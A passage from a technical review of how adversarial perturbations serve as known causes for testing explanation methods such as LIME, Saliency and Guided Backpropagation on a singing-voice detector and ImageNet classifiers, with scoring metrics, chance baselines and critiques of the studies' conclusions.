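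Prinz and Flexer avoid the problem by attacking the waveform, so the result is still a sound whatever the attack adds. They make the conversion to a spectrogram the network's first layer, which lets the backward pass continue through it and give a gradient for every sample of the waveform. Carlini and Wagner had done the same for speech.

An explainer such as SoundLIME marks parts of a spectrogram, so Praher and colleagues convert the clean and the altered waveform and subtract one spectrogram from the other:

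Δ = S(x + δ) − S(x).

The bound on the samples doesn't limit Δ in the same way. A sudden change in a few samples has energy at many frequencies, and the logarithm turns a tiny addition to a nearly silent cell into a large difference. A waveform attack can therefore be very quiet and still leave a large perturbation in the quiet parts of the spectrogram.

Praher and colleagues tested attacks on both waveforms and spectrograms because a waveform attack may obey constraints that are hard to detect when LIME works on spectrograms. The waveform attack changed the classifier's answer for 60.5% of excerpts, and the spectrogram attack did so for 28.4%. The test can use only successful attacks, so it probably favours excerpts whose scores were already close to the threshold. The audio settings that Hoedt and colleagues list are for the spectrogram attack.

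All of these attacks add something like faint noise. *MAIA* (2025) contrasts noise-based attacks on music systems with semantic ones. Dettmer and colleagues instead use a band-pass filter as the perturbation, which lets some frequencies through and weakens others. Such a perturbation would be a poor reference for scoring explanations, because a filter changes whole frequency bands throughout the excerpt and leaves nothing to locate in time.

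### Restricting the attack to one region

If the perturbation covers the whole input, the answer "it is in here somewhere" is correct and useless. One remedy is to allow changes only in a chosen region. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, add this constraint to the basic iterative method. In a formula, it amounts to multiplying each step by a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

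x_(n+1) = clip_ε( x_n − η·m·sign(∇L(f(x_n), t)) ).

They used 112 of their own photographs so that none could have been in the training data of the network, Inception v3. An algorithm divided each photograph into regions of similar colour. They then attacked the ten largest regions one at a time, always with "wolf spider" as the target. In one example, the network classifies a picture of flowers as "wolf spider" after a faint change to a single blossom.

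Attacking several regions of the same photograph prevents an explainer from scoring well by always marking the main object, since that would be right for one region and wrong for most of the others. Göpfert and colleagues discarded attempts that failed or stopped making progress, and kept 608 adversarial examples from at most 1,120 attempts. Those 608 come from regions where a local change was enough to fool the network, and these regions may matter more to the network than average.

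LIME uses a different segmentation algorithm, so its superpixels don't match the attacked regions. Göpfert and colleagues point out that this makes a perfect score almost impossible for LIME.

### Attacking everywhere and trimming

Praher and colleagues instead let the attack change the entire spectrogram. They then cut the perturbation into the same 20 rectangles that LIME uses and keep only the k rectangles with the greatest L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes in the rectangle. They add these k pieces to the clean spectrogram and run the detector again, including the excerpt in the test only if the answer still changes. They do this for k = 1, 3 and 5.

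Suppose the perturbation in the example is largest in A, followed by B, C and D. With k = 2, the trimmed perturbation consists of A and B, the score is 0.53, and the excerpt stays. With k = 1, only A remains, the score is 0.48, and the excerpt drops out. Hoedt and colleagues had 52 audio excerpts left at k = 1, 146 at k = 3 and 215 at k = 5, so the result for a single changed segment, which is the easiest to interpret, comes from the fewest excerpts.

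Because the pieces match LIME's segments exactly, an explainer can get everything right. Trimming also saves compute, since one attack yields answer keys of several sizes, while a restricted attack has to be rerun for each region. But the original attack computed all the pieces together, so a change in A may have been useful only because B changed too, and trimming can keep one and remove the other. A restricted attack optimises the region on its own, so its changes were chosen to work without changes elsewhere.

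In both designs, the unchanged part of the input still contributes to the output. Göpfert and colleagues mention this as a reason explainers also mark pixels outside the attacked region.

### Adding back only the marked parts

An evaluator can still use a perturbation that covers the whole input if they don't test whether the explanation locates it. Praher and colleagues considered checking whether LIME's top segments were the ones that changed most, but rejected this because nobody knows whether the largest changes had the most influence.

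They instead test whether the marked parts are enough to cause the error:

1. Run the explainer on the fully perturbed input and take its top k segments.
2. Start again from the clean input and add the perturbation in those k segments only.
3. Run the classifier and note whether its answer differs from the answer for the clean input.

The label-flip rate is the share of inputs whose label flips. In the example, the explainer marks A and C. With only these two changes, the score is 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.50, just below the threshold, so the label doesn't flip. With A and B, the score is 0.53 and the label flips. With A, B and C, it is 0.55, which is higher than with the full perturbation because the change in D lowers the score.

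Unlike the deletion test, this procedure needs no filler, because every cell has either its clean or its perturbed value. The two values differ only slightly, so the mixed input is much closer to ordinary music than a spectrogram with blank rectangles is, though it may have small jumps at segment edges.

Each input counts as either a success or a failure. Marking A and C brings the detector to 0.50 and marking C and D brings it only to 0.41, yet both count as failures. Over thousands of images, the success rate reflects such differences, because better choices cross the threshold more often. Over a few hundred excerpts, it would help to also record how much the detector's output rises. Here, A and C account for 0.10 of the total rise of 0.14.

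The rate also depends on k. When k equals the number of segments, the evaluator adds the whole perturbation, and every explainer scores 100%. Two explainers can therefore be compared only when they use the same k and the same segments.

### Counting the changed parts that the explainer found

When a perturbation is localised, the evaluator can directly compare its location with the locations the explainer marks. The recovery rate is the share of perturbed segments that the explainer ranks in its top k. Praher and colleagues set k to the number of perturbed segments, so an explainer can't improve its score by marking more of the spectrogram.

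In the example, the trimmed perturbation is in segments A and B. The evaluator reruns the explainer on the trimmed excerpt. If it still marks A and C, it has found one of the two perturbed segments, so its recovery rate is 50%. Marking B and C would also give 50%, even though A has a larger effect than B, because recovery counts segments without weighting them by how much each contributed.

Göpfert and colleagues work with pixels, and the marked area P and the attacked region R usually differ in size. They use the Jaccard index, the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

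J = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|.

J is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. Marking too little lowers J, and so does marking too much, because every extra pixel adds to the denominator. If P is A and C and R is A and B, one segment lies in both sets and three lie in at least one, so J is 1/3. An explainer that marks all four segments includes everything that changed but scores only 2/4.

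| Marked segments | Score with only these changes | Label flips? | Recovery rate | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.53 | yes | 100% | 1 |
| A and C | 0.50 | no | 50% | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.47 | no | 50% | 0.33 |
| C and D | 0.41 | no | 0% | 0 |

The evaluator chooses the size of P. Göpfert and colleagues calculated the index for LIME's top superpixel, then its top two, and so on up to its top 20. The index peaks at an intermediate size because, once the marked superpixels cover the whole attacked region, adding more can only lower it. They then ranked the explainers over all sizes, including those clearly too small or too large for the region.

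They also report a similarity score based on the Hamming distance. The score is the share of all pixels on which the two masks agree. When one mask marks A and C and the other marks A and B, the score is 50%, because both masks mark A and neither marks D. This measure is too generous when the attacked region is small. If an attack covers 5% of a picture, a map that marks nothing scores 95%.

### What guessing would achieve

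In the example, a recovery rate of 50% is no better than chance. There are six ways to choose two of the four segments. One includes both perturbed segments, four include one, and one includes neither. A random choice therefore finds one of the two perturbed segments on average, the same as the explainer did.

In general, a random choice of k segments out of n includes any given segment with probability k/n, so the expected recovery rate is also k/n. The number of possible choices is

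n! / (k!·(n − k)!),

and only one of them contains all k perturbed segments. For one segment out of 20, the chance is 1/20, or 5%. For three out of 20 there are

(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

choices, so a guess finds all three once in 1,140 attempts.

| Perturbed segments | Segments in total | Average recovery by guessing | Chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 1 in 20 |
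| 3 | 20 | 15% | 1 in 1,140 |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 1 in 15,504 |
| 3 | 16 | 19% | 1 in 560 |
| 3 | 11 | 27% | 1 in 165 |

A spectrogram has 20 rectangles and an image has 16, while the number of superpixels averages roughly 11. Part of any advantage of superpixels over rectangles therefore comes from having fewer segments to choose from. Partial success is also easy to overrate, because randomly picking three of 20 segments finds at least one of three perturbed segments about 40% of the time. With five picked and five perturbed, the chance is about 81%.

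### Choosing where the change is largest

Göpfert and colleagues compare their explainers with randomly chosen pixels, which get a very low Jaccard index. Beating this baseline suggests that an explainer has picked up something about the location of the attack, but scattered pixels are easy to beat when the attacked region is a solid block. Suppose an image has 20 equal blocks and one is attacked. Marking 5% of the pixels at random gives an index of about 0.026. Marking one whole block at random gives an average of 0.05, because the index is 1 in one case out of 20 and 0 otherwise. LIME marks whole blocks, so even with no information about the attack it would score almost twice as high on average as random pixels.

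Praher and colleagues use a norm baseline for the label-flip rate, which Hoedt and colleagues also adopt for images. The baseline selects the k segments where the perturbation has the largest norm, without using any explainer. In the example, it selects A and B and flips the label. A random pair flips it only one time in six, so an explainer with a label-flip rate of 40% would beat random choice but fall far below the norm baseline. This harder comparison matters because many perturbations are stronger in some segments than in others, and an explainer should do better than choosing segments blindly.

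The norm baseline requires the difference between the clean and the altered input, while an explainer sees only the altered one. Praher and colleagues acknowledge that the norm would be unknown in a real application. An explainer that scores below this baseline has missed a better selection, but this doesn't mean that the user had a better method available. For recovery from trimmed perturbations, the baseline is useless because the evaluator used the norm to decide which segments to keep. It would score 100% by construction, so chance is the fairer comparison.

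The norm baseline is not an upper limit either. Prinz and Flexer added white noise to recordings at roughly the same loudness as their adversarial perturbations, and their instrument classifier's accuracy fell only from 0.835 to 0.79. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, so a segment with a large perturbation can have little effect on the answer. If the perturbation in the example were largest in D, the baseline would select the one segment that works against the attack. When superpixels differ in area, the norm also tends to favour the larger ones because they have more pixels to add up.

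The size of the changes an attack makes can still be informative. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (Rahnama, 2021) uses the size of a PGD attack's changes to text, sound and images as an explanation in its own right.

An evaluator could find the upper limit on the label-flip rate by testing every possible selection of segments. For three segments out of 20, that takes 1,140 runs of the detector per excerpt, fewer than the 8,192 that Praher and colleagues use for a single LIME explanation. This test would show for how many excerpts some set of three segments could have flipped the label, and so how much of a low label-flip rate is due to the explainer.

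## What did the test show for a singing-voice detector?

LIME found the cause of the detector's error when someone had drawn a visible shape on the spectrogram, but often missed it when the change was too faint to notice. Praher and colleagues showed this in 2021 with four experiments on one network. Hoedt and colleagues reported part of the results again in 2022 and added the sample sizes for one experiment.

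### The detector and its excerpts

The detector is a convolutional network that Schlüter and Lehner designed in 2018, and it was still the state of the art for finding singing in music in 2021. Praher and colleagues chose it partly because detecting singing is a more clearly defined task than recognising a genre, and partly because earlier papers had demonstrated explainers on singing-voice detectors.

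The singing-voice detector was trained and tested on Jamendo, an open collection of 93 songs with about six hours of music, about half of which contains singing. The collection's labels mark when someone is singing, precise to a fraction of a second. Sixty-one songs were used for training, 16 for choosing settings and 16 for testing. The correct label for each 1.6-second excerpt depends only on whether someone is singing at its central frame.

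On the test songs, the detector's error averaged 11.54% over five training runs. It recognised 89.6% of the singing and 87.5% of the passages without singing. Schlüter and Lehner had reported an error of 5.5%, but they also trained on recordings that aren't public. The higher error hardly weakens the test, because LIME is supposed to explain whatever the network does, including its mistakes.

The experiments with faint perturbations cover only excerpts where the attack succeeded, which were 28.4% for the spectrogram attack and 60.5% for the waveform attack. From these, Praher and colleagues drew ten excerpts per test song that had changed from "sing" to "no sing" and ten that had changed the other way, giving at most 160 excerpts per direction for each attack. Excerpts from the same song resemble each other, so the results are less certain than they would be with 160 independent excerpts.

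A preliminary check suggested that LIME's explanations were stable when each used 8,192 samples, so random variation between runs probably didn't cause its misses.

### Shapes drawn on the spectrogram

In 2017 Schlüter showed that people could fool an earlier version of the detector by drawing on the spectrogram. Praher and colleagues did the same with one random "no sing" excerpt per song, adjusting each drawing until the detector's output changed to "sing". They then used LIME to find the three most important segments. In the examples they show, these were the parts with the drawing, and LIME's fidelity scores were relatively high.

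They present this as the point where many evaluations would stop. The marked segments look right and the fidelity score seems to confirm them, so a reader would probably trust the explainer. But the experiment is a demonstration with no success rate, and it is about as easy as such a test can be, because when LIME hides a segment containing part of the drawing, the filler erases that part and the detector's score for "sing" should fall sharply.

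The drawings are still a useful check on the set-up. They show that LIME can find a cause in this network with these segments and this filler, so a faulty implementation alone can't explain its later failures.

### Adding back LIME's top segments

The next experiment used faint perturbations that could cover the whole spectrogram. Praher and colleagues measured how often the label flipped when they applied only the part of the perturbation in LIME's top three segments. Earlier work on singing detectors had shown users that same number of segments.

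| Change of answer | Waveform attack | Spectrogram attack |
|---|---|---|
| "no sing" to "sing" | 53% | 41% |
| "sing" to "no sing" | 21% | 32% |

The label-flip rate, averaged over the two directions, was about 37% for both waveform and spectrogram attacks, so waveform attacks don't appear to be harder to trace with LIME.

Whether the attack changed the output to "sing" or to "no sing" made a larger difference. One possible reason, which neither paper tests, is that signs of a voice in only a few places are enough for the detector to output "sing", whereas an attack aimed at "no sing" has to weaken those signs wherever they occur.

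A low rate could also mean that three segments are too few to flip the label, however well chosen. Praher and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with every number of segments from 1 to 20 and compared LIME with the norm baseline, which picks the segments where the perturbation is largest. The baseline flipped more labels at almost every number. It flipped nearly 100% of them with a fraction of the segments, while LIME needed nearly all 20 to do the same.

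The sample sizes that Hoedt and colleagues give for a later experiment allow an estimate of the gap between LIME and the baseline at three segments. Their audio results appear to come from the spectrogram attack alone, since their label-flip rates of 32% and 41% match that column of the table. The baseline, which uses the three largest pieces of the perturbation, flipped the labels of 146 excerpts. If these came from the same pool of at most 320 excerpts, the baseline flipped at least 46% of the labels, compared with about 37% for LIME. The baseline also failed on roughly half of the excerpts, even though it had access to the perturbation. Much of the low rate in the table is therefore due to the limit of three segments rather than to LIME.

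Neither paper reports how often three randomly chosen segments would have flipped the label. Without that number, the experiment shows that the segments selected by LIME were worse than those selected by the norm baseline, but not that they were better than chance. Testing this would have taken one run of the detector per random choice.

### Taking every segment with a positive weight

Praher and colleagues next added the perturbation in every segment that supported the answer according to LIME, rather than in a fixed number of segments. For each excerpt, they used the same number of segments for the norm baseline.

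| Change of answer | Attack | LIME | Norm baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no sing" to "sing" | waveform | 86% | 99% |
| "no sing" to "sing" | spectrogram | 91% | 98% |
| "sing" to "no sing" | waveform | 49% | 74% |
| "sing" to "no sing" | spectrogram | 44% | 55% |

LIME still trailed the baseline by 7 to 25 percentage points. The smallest gap, about 11 of 160 excerpts, is weak evidence on its own, but LIME trailed in all four comparisons.

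Adding more segments makes a flip easier, so the rates of 86% and 91% are less impressive than they look. Praher and colleagues don't report how many segments had positive weights on average, so it's hard to say how selective these explanations were. The baseline also did much worse when the target was "no sing", so the difference between the two directions comes at least partly from the detector and the perturbations, not from LIME.

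The results for "no sing" are more damaging to LIME. In more than half of these excerpts, the detector still predicted "sing" when the music contained all the parts of the perturbation to which LIME had given a positive weight for "no sing". Some of the necessary changes must have been in segments with a negative or zero weight. This can happen because LIME hides the music in a segment together with the perturbation. A segment full of singing may count against "no sing" overall, even if the faint change inside it pushed the score towards "no sing".

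### One changed segment out of twenty

When a perturbation covers all 20 segments, LIME might fail simply because there are too many causes to choose from. Praher and colleagues therefore also ran LIME on the trimmed perturbations, which keep only the one, three or five largest pieces.

When only one segment was changed, LIME identified it in less than half of the excerpts. This is the clearest result in either paper because only that segment can be the correct explanation, since the detector classified the excerpt wrongly with the change and correctly without it.

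An explainer that is wrong more often than right is unreliable for someone who wants to know why the detector gave an answer. But guessing would be right only 5% of the time. Hoedt and colleagues had 52 excerpts with one changed segment each, so guessing would find two or three of those segments on average, and nine or more in only about one in a thousand such tests. Even a 20% recovery rate would therefore be good evidence that LIME responds to the perturbation, and a rate a little below one half would be far above chance.

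The 5% is calculated as if every segment were equally likely to contain the largest change and equally likely to come first in LIME's ranking. But the detector's answer concerns the central frame, so the attack and LIME may both favour the middle of the excerpt. Four of the 20 segments lie in the middle column, and if both always chose from those four, they would agree by chance in 25% of cases. Neither paper includes a better comparison, which would be to choose the most frequently changed segment for every excerpt without using an explainer.

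With three or five changed segments, LIME rarely found all of them and in some settings found none. Rarely finding them all is compatible with performing well above chance. Random guessing would probably not find all three in any of the 146 excerpts that Hoedt and colleagues had with three changed segments, or all five in any of the 215 with five, so even a few complete successes would be better than chance. Guessing would also miss all three about 60% of the time, so an excerpt in which LIME does the same isn't remarkable.

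The single-segment sample is also unusual, because it contains only excerpts where a small change in one place was enough to change the detector's answer. Many of these excerpts probably had scores close to the threshold from the start. In such an excerpt, changing one segment can change the answer while barely moving the score. LIME ranks segments by how much they move the score, so it may rank that segment low.

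### Fidelity scores for right and wrong explanations

If LIME's fidelity score were higher for correct explanations, a user could discard the explanations with low scores and trust the rest.

Praher and colleagues tested the fidelity score on the excerpts with one changed segment, because they knew which explanations of those excerpts were correct. The average score was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, and the two ranges overlapped strongly. They concluded that a user can't tell from the score whether an explanation has found the most relevant segment.

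LIME's formula can approximate the detector accurately and still give its largest weight to a segment that the attack never touched, such as one with a loud voice. The experiment used too few excerpts to rule out a modest link between fidelity and correctness, but such a link wouldn't help a user decide whether a single explanation is correct.

### How far the conclusions reach

Praher and colleagues conclude that local, model-agnostic explanations, which explain one decision and need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, can't reliably find the most relevant parts of an input unless those parts are rather obvious. They also conclude that people who judge explanations by whether they look reasonable will accept some that don't show the real cause, and that the fidelity score can give a false sense of security.

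The warning against judging explanations by eye has the strongest support. LIME's explanations looked convincing on the drawings, but with the same settings it missed faint changes when applied to the same network. One such case is enough to show that a convincing example doesn't prove an explainer reliable.

The conclusion about model-agnostic explanations is broader than the evidence. LIME was the only explainer in the audio experiments, and other model-agnostic methods don't all weight samples or use a linear formula as LIME does. The experiments also covered only one detector architecture, one task with two possible answers, one grid of segments and one kind of perturbation. The perturbation was a faint pattern that an optimiser computed to push the detector's output across the threshold.

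Hoedt and colleagues argue that their audio and image results together disprove Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that LIME faithfully explains the predictions of "any classifier". A single counterexample refutes a claim about all classifiers, so the argument is sound, provided that the changed segments are the correct explanation. But the results don't show how often LIME fails on other audio classifiers, which a user would want to know.

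The filler is another reason for caution. The three fillers that Praher and colleagues tried gave similar results, so a single bad choice is an unlikely culprit, but all three could still affect the detector. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* reports what three audio classifiers answered when the filler replaced the entire spectrogram of 1,100 clips:

| Filler | Typical top answers |
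|---|---|
| Zero | "Silence" from two networks, "Music" from the third |
| Average energy at each frequency | "Mains hum", "Buzzer" or "Sine wave" |
| Random noise | "White noise" or "Static" |

One of the networks, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), ranked "Mains hum" first for 857 of the 1,100 clips with the average filler. So hiding part of a sound also adds something that the network recognises. The mean filler in the singing experiments was cruder, using one average for the whole excerpt rather than one for each frequency, so it may not resemble a hum. But the singing-voice detector has a single output, so any effect of the filler directly changes the score that LIME is meant to explain.

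### Newer audio networks

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on an audio network from 2025 or 2026, though an obscure one may exist. The result therefore still rests on a network design from 2018. The obstacle isn't technical, since Praher and colleagues made their code public.

Some papers use similar methods for other purposes. In *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, Markert, Parracone and colleagues (2022) ran three explainers on adversarial recordings for the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They compared the resulting maps by eye and found larger importance values than for ordinary speech, a difference they hope to use to detect attacks. They didn't score whether the maps located the perturbation. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) also changes audio classifiers' answers by altering selected frequencies, but its main goal is to discover causes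 rather than to grade existing explainers.

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested whether LIME could locate phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, when explaining a system that recognises them. They used recordings of 630 speakers in which linguists had marked where each phoneme occurs. LIME's top segment was correct for 40% of the phonemes, compared with 3% or less for a random ranking. This resembles the singing result, which was also well above chance but wrong more often than right, although here the cause was ordinary speech rather than an attack.

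Wu and colleagues then hid only segments near the phoneme instead of anywhere in the sentence, and the share rose to 49%. When they also cut the recording into equal slices of 70 milliseconds, it rose to 86%. Part of that second gain comes from easier scoring, because many phonemes overlapped two slices and either one counted as correct. The improvement with a smaller window is still relevant to the singing test, where LIME hides about half of the segments in its random copies.

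Explainers of the same family have done better on newer networks. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) tested LIME-style methods and a version of SHAP on AST and on networks built on wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model. They scored each explanation by the chance that a slice inside the event is rated more important than a slice outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect explanation scores 1. For a network that detects the word "little", every explainer scored close to 1.

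Bolaños and colleagues also trained an emotion-recognition network on data in which they had added coughs to the "happy" recordings. Their best explainer located the coughs with a score of 0.92. This fits what Praher and colleagues found with the drawings, since a cough is an obvious cause. The other tasks assume that the network relies on the annotated event, an assumption the adversarial test avoids. For that reason, Bolaños and colleagues explain only correct predictions.

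In all their tasks, a random forest imitated the network better than a linear formula did. Unlike a linear formula, a random forest can represent a segment whose effect depends on which others are present. LIME's linear formula may also have contributed to its misses on the singing-voice detector, but Praher and colleagues didn't try an alternative.

The choice of test matters as much for newer networks as it did for the singing-voice detector. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* compares four explainers on a network that detects machine faults from sound. It removes one frequency band at a time and checks whether the explainer had ranked the influential bands highly. Occlusion, which hides patches of the spectrogram, reached a correlation of 0.88, while the three gradient-based methods reached 0.40 to 0.54. But the paper acknowledges that the test favours occlusion,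 because both remove parts of the spectrogram.

Tests that remove the parts an explainer marks as important can contradict tests that use a known location. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared four explainers on a detector of faked speech. When they replaced the moments each explainer ranked as most important with noise, GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, came first because its choices reduced the detector's accuracy most. But on partly fake recordings, it was the only explainer that gave more importance to the genuine parts than to the fake ones. Bolaños and colleagues found a similar conflict with a network that counts kick-drum hits. SHAP came first when they scored the explainers by masking the most important slices, and last when they scored them by the known positions of the hits.

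## What did the test show for image classifiers?

Göpfert and colleagues concluded in 2019 that explainers can find the part of a photograph that someone attacked, but Hoedt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that explainers usually can't. Both groups tested Inception v3, and LIME did best in both studies. The conclusions differ more than the evidence does, partly because the groups used different scores and expected different things of an explainer.

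### LIME against two gradient explainers

Göpfert and colleagues compared LIME, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency on 608 adversarial examples, each with changes in a single region of one of their 112 photographs. With 20 sizes of marked area per example, this gave 12,160 comparisons, in which the explainers received ranks from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Explainer | Mean rank by Jaccard index | Mean rank by Hamming score |
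|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Saliency | 2.58 | 2.59 |

LIME's average rank by Jaccard index was 1.36, where 1 would mean it came first in every comparison. If there were no ties, it came first in between 64% of the comparisons (if it was second in all the others) and 82% (if it was third in all the others). The comparisons aren't independent, since each adversarial example contributes 20 and each photograph up to 200, but a lead this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

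Ranks don't show how much of the attacked region an explainer found. The paper plots the Jaccard index itself for only one example, so it's unclear whether LIME typically covered most of the region or a small part of it. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that all three explainers detect a substantial part of the attacked region and do clearly better than random. But their random baseline consisted of scattered pixels, which any explainer that marks solid blocks beats easily.

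Saliency came last, which surprised the researchers. It might be expected to do best because it displays the gradient, which their attack follows. They suggest that the other two explainers focus on meaningful features rather than bare gradients. A simpler contributing factor may be that the researchers discarded all negative slopes from the gradient maps. They did this to match LIME's ranking, which used only superpixels that supported the prediction. This probably removed some of the pixels that the attack relied on, because an attack darkens a pixel when darkening it raises the score of the wrong class, and such a pixel has a negative slope.

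### Why solid blocks have an advantage

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the attack changed a solid region of 1,000, and two explainers mark 1,000 pixels each. One marks a block that partly overlaps the region, and the other marks scattered pixels:

| Marking | Inside the region | Outside | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid block | 600 | 400 | 0.43 |
| Scattered pixels | 300 | 700 | 0.18 |

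In this example, which uses invented numbers, the scattered map marks 30% of the pixels in the attacked region and fewer than 8% of those elsewhere, so the region would stand out to a viewer. Yet the scattered map's score is less than half the block's. This is why Hoedt and colleagues consider the 2019 comparison unfair to gradient explainers.

In their own test, every explainer chose from the same segments. With superpixels, LIME still came first, Guided Backpropagation second and Saliency third on four of the five networks, including Inception v3. So the shape of the marks can't be the only reason for the earlier ranking. But with squares instead of superpixels, LIME's lead on Inception v3 shrank to less than a percentage point.

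### Adding back three segments

The five networks were AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and Inception v3, all convolutional designs from before 2018. The attack succeeded on nearly all of the 50,000 validation images, but Hoedt and colleagues measured label-flip rates on only a tenth of them because explanations take so much computation. They used each explainer's top three segments.

These are the rates in percent for the four explainers without smoothing, first with superpixels:

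| Network | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 52.2 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 27.2 | 27.1 | 36.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 26.5 | 27.9 |

And with the squares of a 4 × 4 grid:

| Network | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | Guided Backpropagation |
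|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.1 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 |
| VGG16 | 28.1 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| DenseNet161 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| Inception v3 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 |

With about 5,000 images per network, chance variation in each rate is at most about 1.4 percentage points either way. LIME's lead with superpixels is far larger than that, but many of the differences with squares are not. Averaged over the five networks, LIME flips 49% of the labels with superpixels, and the other three explainers flip 34% to 39%. With squares, all four explainers average between 22% and 23%.

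In 35 of the 40 combinations, fewer than half of the labels flipped. Hoedt and colleagues conclude that three segments are usually not enough to "explain" a prediction. As in the audio test, a low rate may be due to the limit of three rather than to a poor choice of segments. They again don't report how many labels three random segments would have flipped.

The test is also easier to pass than it may seem, because the label-flip rate counts a change to any class, while the explainer has to explain the one wrong class that the attack targets. Suppose an attack changes the network's answer from "husky" to "toaster", but the perturbation in the top three segments alone changes it only to "malamute". This counts as a flip, even though those segments were not enough to cause the answer "toaster". An image network with 1,000 classes has many such near neighbours, while the singing-voice detector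 has none.

### Do superpixels give better explanations?

The rates roughly double for LIME when superpixels replace squares, and rise by more than half for the gradient explainers. Hoedt and colleagues first comment that explanations appear more meaningful with superpixels. But the comparison isn't fair, because three of 16 squares cover 19% of the picture, while three of about 11 superpixels cover about 27% if they are average in size. Adding back more of the perturbation makes a flip more likely, whatever the quality of the explanation.

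They therefore ran a second comparison in which they added the same percentage of segments for squares and superpixels, from 20% to 100%. LIME still did better with superpixels, but the gradient explainers did better with squares. They show this for LIME, Integrated Gradients and Saliency on ResNet-50 and report that it holds for every network. So the gradient explainers' higher rates with superpixels came from adding more of the perturbation, and superpixels themselves made those explainers worse.

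It is less clear why LIME is the exception. Its explanations may really be better, because a superpixel tends to follow the outline of an object, and hiding a whole ear or wheel may give LIME more information than hiding a square with half an ear and some background.

Another possibility is that LIME ranks large superpixels higher. Hiding a superpixel that covers 20% of the picture removes four times as many pixels as hiding one that covers 5%, so it will often change the output more. Averaging a gradient map within each segment removes this effect of size. When the evaluator adds back the perturbation in the same percentage of segments for each method, LIME's top-ranked segments would cover more of the picture, so the label would flip more often. Squares have equal areas, which would explain why LIME's lead almost disappears with them.

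Both explanations fit the results. Comparing the explainers at equal area would distinguish between them, but the paper counts the chosen segments and doesn't give their area. Area can't explain LIME's lead in the 2019 test, where all three explainers marked the same number of pixels, but there LIME had the advantage of marking solid blocks. Each study therefore gives a different reason to doubt that LIME was better at finding causes. In the one condition with neither advantage, equal squares, the explainers hardly differed.

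### Smoothing helps some maps and harms others

The other nine explainers are smoothed versions of the three gradient methods. SmoothGrad is representative, because with superpixels the choice among the three kinds of smoothing changed the rate by at most 2.6 percentage points for any network and explainer. The label-flip rates in percent, again with three superpixels, were:

| Network | Saliency | Saliency with SmoothGrad | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad |
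|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.8 | 54.3 | 60.2 | 49.6 |
| VGG16 | 40.6 | 43.3 | 49.4 | 39.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 36.2 | 33.7 |
| DenseNet161 | 22.8 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 14.1 |
| Inception v3 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 27.9 | 25.2 |

Hoedt and colleagues write that smoothing raised the rate on ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and Inception v3 for all the smoothed explainers. Their figures support this for Saliency and Integrated Gradients, whose rates rose by 4 to 10 points on these networks. But the rate for Guided Backpropagation fell on all five networks with every kind of smoothing.

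They also conclude that the plain gradient explainers usually outperform their smoothed versions. With superpixels, the smoothed version has a lower label-flip rate in 23 of 45 comparisons and a higher one in 22, so "usually" is too strong for this test. Without Guided Backpropagation, the smoothed version does better in 22 of 30 comparisons. With squares, it does better in 18 of 30, always on the same three networks. The conclusion fits the test with localised perturbations better, because the plain versions were slightly ahead there.

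Smoothing may affect the networks differently because slopes vary more erratically from pixel to pixel in the deeper ones, so averaging has more noise to remove. It may not help Guided Backpropagation because that method already discards negative slopes, which leaves less to cancel. That doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation loses 10 points on AlexNet, though. The paper offers no direct evidence for either explanation.

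Smoothing narrows LIME's lead on the newer networks. On Inception v3, the best smoothed version of Saliency reaches 36.7%, about 4 points below LIME, whereas plain Saliency is 14 points below. With squares instead of superpixels, smoothed Saliency scores higher than LIME, at 18.2% against 15.1%. The claim that LIME is the best explainer for images should therefore be limited to superpixels.

### Two statements about the norm baseline

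In the image test, all the explainers did slightly better on AlexNet and Inception v3 than the norm baseline, which picks the segments with the largest changes. On DenseNet161, only LIME did better. Hoedt and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the explainers they investigated surpass the baseline, but in their results they write that the explainers are at least on par with it. In the audio test, LIME did worse than the baseline.

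The more cautious version is more reliable. The plotted comparison covers only the four plain explainers with superpixels, not all thirteen explainers. On DenseNet161, plain Guided Backpropagation flipped 19.4% of the labels at three segments and didn't exceed the baseline. Its three smoothed versions flipped between 14% and 15%, which was probably below the baseline, contrary to the statement in the conclusion.

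### Differences between networks

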